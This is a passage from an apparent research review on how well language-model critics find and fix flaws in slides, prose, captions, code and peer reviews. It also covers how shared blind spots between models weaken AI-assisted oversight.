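Training on one kind of image may not help with another. An and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to assess the aesthetics of photographs. These models answered 41% and 29% of the yes/no questions about graphic designs correctly, while the general models managed at least 56%. The two photograph models are small and older, so they may also have struggled with the question format. An and colleagues' own trained model improved, but its training and test designs were altered by the same method. The main results don't show how well it would find the flaws in real drafts,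 which often have several at once.

The best evidence of transfer comes from text. Wang and colleagues took all their human critiques from one dataset, HelpSteer3, yet the bonus also improved the model's choices on the six other benchmarks, by between 0.4 percentage points on a test of creative writing and 3.2 on a general benchmark. The model was comparing two written answers in every case, so these gains show transfer to new topics but not to a new kind of task.

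## Whether the proposed fixes work

A critic may correctly report that two elements on a slide overlap and then suggest a move that leaves them overlapping or pushes one off the edge. The weakest test of a fix is to have people read it and judge whether it would help. Making the change and showing people the result is a better test. Measuring the result is better still for flaws that software can detect reliably, such as overlaps, but measurement can't show whether a paragraph has become less hackneyed.

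### Repair plans on paper

Zhang and colleagues took 50 slides from their test of slide critics, along with two lists of flaws that GPT-4o had reported for each slide, one produced without guidance and one with the taxonomy's definitions. GPT-4o then wrote a step-by-step repair plan from each list. Three master's students in design and human-computer interaction, who did not know the taxonomy, saw each slide beside its two plans in random order. They rated every step and judged whether each plan would significantly improve the slide. Each student took about two hours, or 2.4 minutes per slide.

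The students judged, by majority vote, that at least one plan would improve 41 of the 50 slides. They preferred the plan based on the definitions for 36 of the 41 and had no preference for four. In one case, the definitions had led GPT-4o to propose no changes to a slide without substantial flaws, and the students preferred that to the other plan. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for preferences and between 0.52 and 0.57 for the ratings of steps, about twice the 0.26 among the people who had labelled the slides from scratch. This fits the idea that checking a specific complaint is easier than finding the flaw.

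The paper gives the ratings of steps only as percentages. The counts in brackets are the smallest whole numbers that match them.

| Rating of the step | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is accurate | 28.9% (46) | 59.0% (49) |
| The flaw is a false alarm | 34.6% (55) | 9.6% (8) |
| The flaw is not critical | 13.8% (22) | 7.2% (6) |
| The fix is implementable | 27.7% (44) | 63.9% (53) |
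| The fix is unnecessary | 45.3% (72) | 16.9% (14) |
| The fix is generic or ineffective | 7.5% (12) | 2.4% (2) |

If these counts are right, the definitions hardly changed the number of real flaws in the plans. They mainly removed false alarms and unnecessary changes, which cut the plans to about half their length.

The students judged the complaints directly instead of matching them to labels, so the gain in precision can't come from GPT-4o learning the annotators' vocabulary. But the prompt with the definitions also told GPT-4o to be cautious about several kinds of flaw. A plain request to report only serious problems might have removed many of the same weak complaints. The plans also looked different in the published examples. Those based on the definitions explain why each flaw matters and break the fix into separate steps, which may have made them more persuasive.

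Nobody carried out the plans, and at least one of the published examples would probably have failed. On a slide about virtual reality, the words "Virtual Reality Gaming" run off the left edge and an image covers part of them. The plan based on the definitions moves the left edge of the text from 0 to 0.05 of the slide's width, and the left edge of the image from 0.025 to 0.1. The image would then start only 5% of the slide's width to the right of where the text starts, and would still cover most of the three words. The plan includes a step to check again and adjust the positions if necessary, but the user would have to find positions that work. The plan written without the definitions looks less precise, but its instruction to move the text clear of the image would have solved the problem.

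The definitions can also narrow what a critic looks for. For a slide about prototyping, the plan written without them included correcting misspellings such as "Prototfiping". The plan based on the definitions covered misaligned headings, cut-off text and overlapping arrows but not spelling, because the taxonomy has no category for it.

### Edits to prose

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, compared texts after editing. They turned published, human-written paragraphs into writing instructions and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write a new paragraph from each. Professional writers largely agreed on the faults in the results, which the researchers grouped into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Eighteen writers then used the categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs of literary fiction and creative non-fiction, making 8,035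 edits, or almost eight per paragraph. No model's writing was clearly better than the others'.

The researchers also had models edit paragraphs. They put examples of the writers' edits in the prompt and asked the model to find and rewrite the weak passages. Professional writers who compared the versions tended to prefer paragraphs edited by another writer, then those edited by a model, then the unedited ones.

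This is better evidence than the ratings of slide plans because people judged the finished text and the versions they compared differed only in the edits. It suggests that models can improve prose by using experts' categories and examples, though not as much as a professional can. The models are now old, so the gap may have changed. A preference for the whole paragraph also doesn't show that every edit improved it, since readers might still prefer a version in which the model removed five clichés and added one of its own.

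Some good edits add information that wasn't in the draft. One model-written paragraph described a father and daughter visiting a restaurant every other Thursday. A writer's edit added that they had been coming for two years, since the mother died. A fiction writer is free to invent this detail, but a model that invented one to fix a vague sentence in a financial report would introduce a false claim. Fixes therefore need to be checked against the facts even when they improve the writing.

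### Checking the layout after every edit

*REDECK* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns scientific papers into presentations and tests each repair as soon as a model has made it. The system makes one small edit at a time, such as resizing a text box. After each edit, software renders the slides (turns the code into the image a viewer would see) and reports text that overflows its box, elements that overlap or run off the slide, and code that doesn't work. Most other slide systems rewrite a whole slide or presentation before rendering and critiquing it.

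The report also gives the positions and sizes of the main elements. It consists only of text, because the researchers found that screenshots after every edit often caused the model to hallucinate. Its main figure is

change = violations now − violations at the start

The model may let this number rise temporarily. For example, enlarging some text may make it overflow until the model also enlarges the box. The model can undo an edit that went wrong, and it can submit its work only when the change is zero or less. This rule prevents a round of edits from adding to the total, but it doesn't guarantee a repair, because fixing one overlap and creating another also gives a change of zero.

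Layout geometry accounted for only 27% of the 264 early-run failures that the researchers labelled by hand. Others included missing content (20%), visual style (16%), a weak narrative (14%) and factual errors (12%). ReDeck therefore also has a critic that reviews the presentation at the start of each round. The critic chooses three to five checks from a library of 237 and keeps a list of unresolved issues. Only the critic can mark an issue as resolved, so the model that edits the slides can't approve its own work.

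Tian and colleagues show how the layout report changes the outcome on one slide, which is 1,280 pixels wide. Its title is too pale, its bullet points overlap a chart, and a box with the main message runs 60 pixels off the right edge. Without the layout report, the revision went as follows:

1. The critic reported the overlap and said the message box looked lost at the bottom. The model narrowed the bullet points, which solved the overlap, but also moved the box up, where it covered the chart.
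2. The critic reported that the box covered the chart. The model enlarged the chart, whose right edge then ran off the slide.
3. The critic said the lower left looked empty. The model added a row of key figures there, on top of the bullet points.

The slide now had five layout problems instead of three, although each edit responded to a reasonable comment.

With the layout report, the model also narrowed the bullet points and then enlarged the chart. The report immediately showed that the chart ran off the slide, so the model undid that edit. It then turned the message box into a band across the bottom and darkened the title, which left no layout problems. After feedback from the critic that the key figures should stand out more, the model added a row of them without creating a new problem.

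### Measured gains from the layout report

The researchers tested different kinds of feedback on presentations of 100 papers. GPT-5.4 edited the presentations, starting from the same drafts for each kind of feedback. It also judged the results. It checked for clipped text, overlaps, cropped images and elements off the slide, answered 20 multiple-choice questions about each paper using only the slides, and scored how well each presentation organized its information.

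| Feedback during revision | Slides without a layout flaw | Quiz answers correct | Organization (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 64.1% | 80.4% | 62.8 |
| Written critique after each round | 68.2% | 76.8% | 60.5 |
| Critique based on screenshots after each round | 78.4% | 78.2% | 65.1 |
| ReDeck's critic only | 60.8% | 78.7% | 63.5 |
| Layout report after each edit only | 80.2% | 78.5% | 59.4 |
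| ReDeck's critic and layout report | 91.5% | 88.6% | 71.2 |

The full system cut the share of slides with a layout flaw from 35.9% to 8.5%. The gains were similar when Gemini 3.1 or Claude 4.6 did the editing. The share of slides with a flaw rose to 12.6% when the model got a report only after every four edits, and to 17.9% after every eight.

To check the judge, two people who did not write the paper labelled 150 slides. The judge, GPT-5.4, flagged 86% of the slides they considered flawed and passed 92% of those they considered clean. It would therefore pass only about 92% of slides even if none were flawed, so ReDeck's 91.5% is close to the highest score we could expect.

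However, the test checks for much the same flaws as the layout report, so part of the gain comes from the model fixing flaws the report had listed. The improvements over the first draft were smaller on benchmarks by other researchers. On one of these, SlidesGen-Bench, correct quiz answers rose from 77.2% to 79.0%, compared with 80.4% to 88.6% on the paper's own quiz. On another, DeckBench, a layout score rose from 0.941 to 0.968.

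ReDeck's advantage over other systems might also come from starting with better drafts. To rule this out, Tian and colleagues swapped drafts between ReDeck and DeepPresenter, an earlier system that inspects rendered slides but doesn't check the layout after each edit. The table shows the share of slides without a layout flaw after revision.

| Source of the first draft | Revised by DeepPresenter | Revised by ReDeck |
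|---|---|---|
| DeepPresenter | 66.8% | 87.0% |
| ReDeck | 72.0% | 91.5% |

ReDeck's revisions were about 20 points better than DeepPresenter's with either set of drafts, but each presentation took about an hour and cost $1.74, compared with seven minutes and $0.12 for DeepPresenter. When the researchers let DeepPresenter spend as much as ReDeck on revising ReDeck's drafts, its result rose only from 72.0% to 78.0%. A version of ReDeck that used a cheaper model for most of the work achieved 89.8% for $0.28, so the method doesn't need the most expensive model throughout.

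The loop also works on PowerPoint files, where the share of slides without a layout flaw rose from 58% to 82%. The researchers did not test it on animations or on slides available only as PDFs.

### When more criticism makes slides worse

ReDeck's critic normally runs only a few of its 237 checks each round. When Tian and colleagues had it run all of them every round, only 62.8% of slides had no layout flaw, slightly fewer than in the first draft. With the layout report and no critic, 80.2% of slides had no flaw, so running every check cancelled the benefit of the report.

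The critic raised new complaints about style in every round, and the edits made in response broke layouts that had been fine. Repaired problems reappeared much more often than in the normal version, accounting for 23.5% rather than 8.2% of recorded issue outcomes, which include issues whose status did not change. Even the normal version had about one such reversal for every eight repairs. The researchers estimate that the layout report caught and undid 73% of potential reversals before they reached the critic's list.

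Each run was limited to 150 model calls, and a run that reached the limit submitted whatever slides it had. This may be how some of the broken layouts got through despite the rule against submitting slides with more violations.

Precision matters more when a model automatically follows a critic's advice than when a person reviews it first. A person can take the time to sort through twenty complaints about a slide and ignore the trivial ones, but a model that acts on all twenty risks breaking something with each edit. Even a correct complaint is not worth acting on if the edit is likely to do more harm than the flaw.

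### Inspecting finished slides

*SLIDELAB* (Vats, Sharma and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler loop to revise presentations of scientific papers. GPT-5.5 inspects an image of each finished slide and returns corrected code if it finds a layout problem. The system renders the corrected slide and GPT-5.5 inspects it again, for up to three rounds. Another step compares the slides with the paper to find unsupported claims and wrong numbers.

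To evaluate the presentations, the researchers simulated a conference talk in which language models played the audience and an examiner who had read the paper. They ranked each presentation against others of the same paper on measures such as factual errors, figure errors and design, then averaged the ranks into a score from 0 to 1. Removing the layout inspection lowered SlideLab's score from 0.70 to 0.58, and only removing the initial planning step lowered it more.

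A second test on 30 papers used one model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, for all the text and code. Removing the inspection lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.60 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and from 0.78 to 0.69 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It's reassuring that both scores fell, but they are based on ranks, so they don't measure how many flaws the inspection repaired or introduced.

The inspection seems to have worked better than the similar loop that Pan and colleagues tested. Their reviewer, GLM-4.6V-Flash, usually approved flawed slides after one round, and a review loop can only repair flaws that the reviewer reports. The difference may come from the model, though the two studies also used different measures.

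After the fact-checking step, the simulated examiner still counted 0.71 unsupported claims or other factual problems per slide, the lowest figure of the five systems tested. The examiner may count some errors more than once. When the researchers planted a single false number in each of 15 presentations, its count rose by 1.51 on average.

### What people thought of the revised presentations

People have also compared both systems' presentations with those of competitors. Tian and colleagues showed three annotators presentations that ReDeck and DeepPresenter had made of 45 papers, without telling them which system made each one. A majority of the annotators preferred ReDeck's presentation overall for 33 papers (73%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 84%) and considered it more faithful to the paper for 31.

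Vats and colleagues asked 15 volunteers, some of whom had written papers used in the test, which of four presentations of a paper they would use to give a talk on it. SlideLab's presentation won for 23 of 30 papers, and the one from Kimi Slides, a commercial product, won for the other seven. DeepPresenter and Manus, another commercial product, won for none.

These results show that systems with repair loops can produce presentations people like, but not how much the repairs contributed. SlideLab's competitors also differed from it in how they planned content and made figures. ReDeck's first drafts already scored 62.8 for organization, well above the 55.1 of DeepPresenter's finished presentations. We have good measurements of the repairs to slide layouts, but neither study asked people to compare a draft with its own revision, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for prose.

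### Whether the critique or the revision fails

When a revision doesn't improve the work, the critique may have been wrong, or the model may have failed to act on a correct one. In the study of repair plans, the critique seems to have been the weaker step. Without the definitions, the plans contained about 46 accurate flaws and 44 implementable fixes. With the definitions, they contained about 49 and 53. The study doesn't report how often an accurate flaw was paired with an implementable fix, but once GPT-4o had identified a real flaw, it could apparently suggest a sensible fix in most cases. Tyen and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning, where older models corrected mistakes much better once they were given the location.

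In ReDeck, by contrast, slides revised with only the critic scored 78.7% on the quiz, no better than the first draft's 80.4%. When the model also got the layout report, the score rose to 88.6%. The layout report doesn't cover missing findings or wrong numbers, so the critic's advice about content must have been useful all along. The model evidently couldn't act on that advice without causing other problems until it got feedback on the effects of its edits.

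The gain needed both the critic and the layout report. Better layout alone could have raised the quiz score, because the judge answered from images of the slides, where an overlap could hide a correct answer. But the layout report without the critic left the score at 78.5%, even though it made far more slides free of layout flaws.

The critic also needs to see the slides to give good advice about design, though it can give good advice about content without seeing them. Tian and colleagues tested the full system with a critic that read only the code. The quiz result hardly changed (88.4%), but the share of slides without a layout flaw fell to 74.2%. This is lower than the 80.2% for the layout report with no critic, so the critic's advice made the layout worse.

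Planning a fix and carrying it out require different abilities. GPT-4o could write "move the text clear of the image" without knowing where the free space was. The model that edits the slide has to choose a position, and an error of a few pixels can create another overlap. Studies that evaluate only the plan will therefore tend to overestimate how well the fixes work, especially for layout. The overestimate should be much smaller for a misspelled word, where the critique makes the fix obvious.

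### Damaging critiques in different ways

Cen and colleagues studied the critique more directly, using video captions. In their workflow, a model drafts a caption, a trained expert critiques it, and the model revises the caption using the critique. The expert keeps correcting the critique until the revised caption is right, so a critique enters the dataset only once it has led to a correct revision. Reviewers then check the work, and both experts and reviewers earn bonuses for accuracy.

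The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage these critiques in one of three ways: replacing a correct point with a false one, removing a necessary correction, or keeping the complaint but removing the fix. To see how each could affect a revision, suppose a draft caption describes a man in white filmed by a still camera, when he is actually wearing black and the camera follows him.

| Critique | Caption after a literal revision | Errors left |
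|---|---|---|
| "He is wearing black, and the camera follows him" | A man in black, followed by the camera | 0 |
| Inaccurate: "He is wearing blue, and the camera follows him" | A man in blue, followed by the camera | 1 |
| Incomplete: "He is wearing black" | A man in black, filmed by a still camera | 1 |
| Without fixes: "He isn't wearing white, and the camera isn't still" | Depends on what the model sees or guesses | 0 to 2 |

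An inaccurate critique can also damage a caption that was correct to begin with, while an incomplete one leaves it alone.

Cen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on each set of critiques instead of measuring individual revisions like these. They tested the model on three tasks: writing captions, distinguishing corrected captions from drafts, and writing critiques. They scored the texts with BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words a text shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Guessing would be right half the time on the second task.

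| Critiques used in training | Captions (BLEU-4) | Corrected caption recognized | Critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only corrected captions | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's, without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's, after seeing the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Experts', made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Experts', made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
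| Experts', with fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Experts', before the reviewers' check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Experts', after the reviewers' check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |

Training on the best critiques raised the caption score by 6.2 points over training on corrected captions alone, although the model also learned from labels showing which captions were correct. Damaging the critiques in any of the three ways removed most of that gain, and making them inaccurate removed almost all of it.

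Gemini's own critiques did little better than the damaged ones, even when Gemini was given the video. This suggests that in 2025 an expert's critiques were much more useful for training than a strong model's, at least for describing camera work and movement. The reviewers' check also made a large difference, so even trained experts evidently made enough mistakes that having a second person check their work was worthwhile.

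The ranking of the three kinds of damage is less certain. Gemini could add false complaints to critiques of correct captions, but it couldn't remove corrections from critiques that had none, so the inaccurate set probably contained more damaged examples. BLEU-4, like ROUGE-L, also rewards wording similar to the reference, so a model trained on critiques that never say "black, not white" may score lower even if it notices the error just as well.

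The results may also differ for a single revision. A model with access to the video could check the color of the man's clothes once a critique has identified white as wrong, so leaving out the correct color might do little harm. A false correction is more harmful if the model relies on the critique more than on the video.

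## What happens when people rely on model critics

Suppose a long document has 100 flaws, and a critic with a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.60 reviews it. The critic raises 100 flags, of which 60 point to real flaws and 40 are false. It misses the other 40 flaws. The review's value to a reader depends on whether she can check the flags.

| Reader | Real flaws accepted | False flags accepted | Flaws that remain |
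|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every flag correctly | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Can't check, accepts every flag | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Can't check, rejects half the flags at random | 30 | 20 | 70 |

Checking the flags removes the false ones but doesn't reveal the 40 flaws the critic didn't flag. A reader who can't check the flags can accept fewer false ones only by overlooking more real flaws, and vice versa.

A reader may also find flaws herself. If she spots 30% of flaws unaided and her misses are unrelated to the critic's, she will find 12 of the 40. She will find fewer if she and the critic tend to overlook the same flaws, or if she stops looking once she has a list of 100 complaints.

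### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on whether model critiques help people. They trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom when it takes place in the video game Minecraft, and the critique points out that the summary should mention the game.

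Paid labelers then looked for flaws in summaries. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. The model wrote a third of the summaries. People wrote another third as well as they could and wrote the last third to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to detect.

Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major ones.

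To check whether the labelers had accepted false critiques, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to describe the flaw they had hidden and to judge the labelers' critiques.

| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

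The model helped, although more than half of the labelers still missed the hidden flaw. Labelers submitted more critiques in total, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid critiques must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The labelers could have checked every critique against the text. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was fairly easy for people, so they present the result as a proof of concept for harder tasks. The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of labelers, so it may mostly have pointed out what another labeler would have noticed.

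### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to identify what is wrong with it. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first chose the answer that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. The second had the model critique each answer and chose the one whose reported flaw a person judged less serious. If the model's estimates lead to better choices than its critiques, it has some information that is missing from its critiques.

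If half of all answers are flawed, 25% of randomly drawn pairs will have two sound answers, 25% will have two flawed ones, and 50% will have one of each. The method of choosing between the answers affects whether the chosen one is sound only in the mixed pairs.

| Method | Right choice in mixed pairs | Chosen answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 25% + 25% = 50% |
| Critiques | 60% | 25% + 30% = 55% |
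| The model's estimates | 80% | 25% + 40% = 65% |
| Perfect choice | 100% | 25% + 50% = 75% |

The gap in this example is 10 percentage points. In the experiments, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques for summaries and for logic puzzles where a critique had to name a condition the answer violated. The critiques did better for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap for summaries stayed about the same as models grew larger.

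Some of this gap may arise because a model can judge a summary to be poor without finding a flaw it could describe. For instance, it might recognize a writing style that often goes with poor summaries. These models are also very old, but Wang and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose the better answer for flawed reasons suggests that the gap persisted in later models.

The gap matters for oversight because a warning without a reason is hard to use. A reader who learns only that a 30-page document is probably flawed has to search all 30 pages for the problem, but she can go straight to a specific sentence if the model has flagged one.

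Saunders and colleagues also measured how much harder it is to fault the work of better models. Labelers found nothing to criticize in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. Even so, larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries.

### Programmers working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested the same idea on code with CriticGPT, which they compared with contractors who had a median of five years of Python experience. The contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it and look things up. The people who inserted the bugs had access to a critic and tried to make sure it missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

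CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. In blind comparisons, people preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and partly to their not knowing particular software libraries well. They say some programmers could surely beat the model.

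In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. On natural bugs, the results were as follows:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

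This matches the example at the start of the section. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they removed some false flags and found little that the model had missed. They might have added more if they had listed problems themselves before seeing the model's comments, but the researchers did not test this.

The teams still did better than a more cautious model would have done. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

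predicted quality + bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which have more coverage but less precision. The teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did at a similar level of coverage, whatever the bonus.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When people rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

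These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The critique may also have persuaded some reviewers to rate an answer lower than it deserved. But CriticGPT evidently found hundreds of real errors that people had missed. The result also suggests that about three quarters of the problems it reported in these answers were false or minor, or at least didn't convince the reviewer.

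### Feedback to peer reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The model criticized the reviews, not the papers. It looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it.

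Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested improvements to each review. The same model then merged the suggestions, removed inaccurate or petty ones, and formatted the rest. Finally, automatic tests checked that the feedback was constructive, was addressed to the reviewer, didn't merely repeat the review, and had the right format. None of these tests checked whether the feedback was right about the paper.

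The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison may slightly overstate the effect of the feedback, because the system sent none to 2,692 of the chosen reviews, which it rated as good enough already. But reviewers still revised at least 22.4% of all the reviews chosen for feedback, so the feedback caused many of the revisions.

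Reviewers adopted about 18% of the 69,836 suggestions, according to a language model that compared the reviews before and after revision. Thakkar and colleagues also selected 100 pairs of original and revised reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised one in 89% of the pairs. Because of how the pairs were selected, this result doesn't measure how much the average review improved.

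The feedback also made authors' replies to reviews 6% longer and reviewers' answers to those replies 5.5% longer. The share of papers accepted did not change significantly. Longer discussions may be more thorough, but they aren't evidence that the reviews became more accurate.

We can infer little from a reviewer's decision to adopt a model's suggestion. In one published example, a reviewer had criticized a paper for covering only image classification. The model's feedback suggested asking the authors about other tasks and offered two sample questions, which the reviewer pasted into the review word for word. The criticism became more specific, but the reviewer may not have thought the questions were important.

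Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After feedback that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The feedback seems to have been correct, but the reviewer replaced the question with a more demanding one instead of dropping it.

The system rarely told reviewers they had misread a paper, because the researchers required a direct quotation as proof. Most of its suggestions were requests for more detail, which may be unhelpful but can hardly be false. The trial is therefore good evidence that people respond to model feedback, but weak evidence about whether they can tell correct critiques from wrong ones.

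### Why acting on a comment doesn't make it right

Automatic code reviewers raise the same problem on a larger scale. No one has labelled all the bugs in the code that programmers submit, so a company can't calculate its reviewer's recall. The company can easily count how often programmers change their code after a comment, so it is tempting to use that count as a measure of quality.

A programmer may make an unnecessary change because it takes less time than arguing with the reviewer. She may also ignore a correct warning about a rare crash because her deadline is tomorrow.

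Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, of which 60 are correct. Programmers who can check the comments act on 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Programmers who can't tell which are correct act on 54% of each kind.

| Programmers | Correct comments acted on | Wrong comments acted on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can partly tell which are correct | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Can't tell which are correct | 32 | 22 | 54 |

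The company would report the same 54% in both cases. If a coding model applied every comment automatically, the figure would be 100% however bad the comments were. None of these figures would reflect the bugs the reviewer missed.

Some of the changes people make after a model's comment would have happened without it. The ICLR trial's control group shows how many reviewers revised their reviews without model feedback, but a simple count of changes after comments has no such comparison. If the count comes from the company that built the model reviewer, the company also chose which comments to include and what counts as acting on one.

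A better check would be to have independent programmers test a random sample of comments, including ones that people ignored. To estimate recall, they would also have to search some of the code for bugs the reviewer missed, or insert bugs themselves.

### Writers who revise with a rubric

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) measured whether work improved after feedback. They asked 48 university students to revise short argumentative essays with help from GPT-4.1. One group saw an overall score and a general comment. Another saw a rubric with a score for each of four criteria: content, organization, vocabulary and language use. The third used iRULER, which let them click on the rubric to see why the essay had earned a score, why it had not earned a higher one, and what revisions would raise it.

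The model then scored the original and revised essays, once with the rubric and once without. The table shows the average gain on a 100-point scale.

| Feedback | Gain when scored with the rubric | Gain when scored without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score and general comment | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Rubric with scores | 23.8 | 19.2 |
| iRULER | 30.8 | 26.7 |

Students given the plain rubric gained 7.6 points more than those given general comments when the scorer used the same rubric, but only 3.1 points more when it didn't. Much of the rubric's apparent benefit may come from writers knowing what would earn points. iRULER's advantage over general comments was large whether or not the scorer used the rubric, though the same model suggested its revisions and scored the essays.

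The students also revised one essay without help before the main task and another afterwards. In the iRULER group, revision improved the second essay by about 10 points more than the first, compared with about 4 points more in the group with general comments. The students seem to have learned something they could use without the tool, at least for the rest of an hour-long session.

Two experienced English tutors scored 96 of the revised essays without knowing which feedback the students had received. Their total scores agreed closely with the model's when it used the rubric (weighted kappa 0.88) and less closely when it didn't (0.76). Agreement between the tutors and the model on individual criteria ranged from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use. The tutors agreed with each other more closely on content (0.80 on a similar measure).

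This makes it fairly likely that the essays really improved. The evidence would be stronger if the tutors' own scores showed the same differences between the three groups. Agreement on total scores was lower, at 0.68, on 640 essays by English learners that other experts had already scored.

### Shared blind spots

Adding a second critic helps only if it catches flaws the first one missed. Suppose each critic finds 60 of 100 flaws. If their misses are unrelated, the second critic would catch 24 of the 40 flaws the first missed, leaving 16. If they miss exactly the same flaws, all 40 remain. A reader may not notice the difference, because two critics have reviewed the work in both cases.

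*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistakes. It starts from an older measure that works like kappa but compares whether two models are right or wrong on the same questions.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82. If both are in fact wrong on five questions, they are both right on 85 and agree on 90. The similarity is then

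(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Each model now shares half of its mistakes with the other, compared with the tenth expected by chance. If one model checked the other's answers by solving the questions itself, it would make the same kind of error on five of the ten wrong answers. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for each model's confidence.

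They then asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct, without showing them the right answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had answered 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%.

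More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, which could explain part of the correlation between similarity and the judge's score. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally weaker for larger judges.

The researchers also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For pairs of models with similar ability from different developers, the more accurate the pair, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A critic from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

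Goel and colleagues also found, across 12 pairs of models, that a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels gained more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. For the same reason, a critic that differs from the model whose work it reviews may be more useful, even if it is less capable overall.

All of these models are now old. The similarity measure covers only multiple-choice questions, while critics of slides or essays write free text, and two critics can overlook the same flaw for many reasons. The results are also correlations, since the researchers could not make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

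Newer evidence from planted errors suggests that models miss some, but not all, of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues combined six models, which together caught more errors than the best one alone but still missed almost 17%. Independent critics would probably have done better. If each of the other five had independently caught just 30% of the errors that the best one missed, the six together would have missed fewer than 5% of all the planted errors.

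The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes and reviews the work. A model that confuses a rise of 10 percentage points with a rise of 10% might make this mistake on a slide about market share and then approve the slide in review. The reader can't tell from the approval alone whether the slide is correct or the model made the same mistake twice.

Shared mistakes can also spread through training. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels used to train models while adding new, consistent ones. When labelers work alone, their oversights partly cancel out, but if they all rely on one critic, its oversights appear throughout the data, and a model trained on these labels may learn them. The consistency could also make the labels look more reliable than they are, as it does when judges agree on the wrong reading of a rubric.

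### Whether a taxonomy helps someone who can't check

When a critic writes freely, a reader can't tell whether it checked for a kind of flaw it doesn't mention. If it has to report separately on each category in a taxonomy, such as contrast, alignment and sources, the reader can see that it reported nothing about sources and ask about them, even if she couldn't find the flaws herself.

However, "no problems with sources" is also a claim that she can't check. It's more useful if researchers have measured the critic's precision and recall for each category on similar work. She can then estimate how many flaws the critic missed:

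real flaws = flags × precision / recall

Suppose a critic raises 20 flags in each of two categories.

| Category | Flags | Precision | Recall | Real flaws among the flags | Estimated real flaws | Estimated flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
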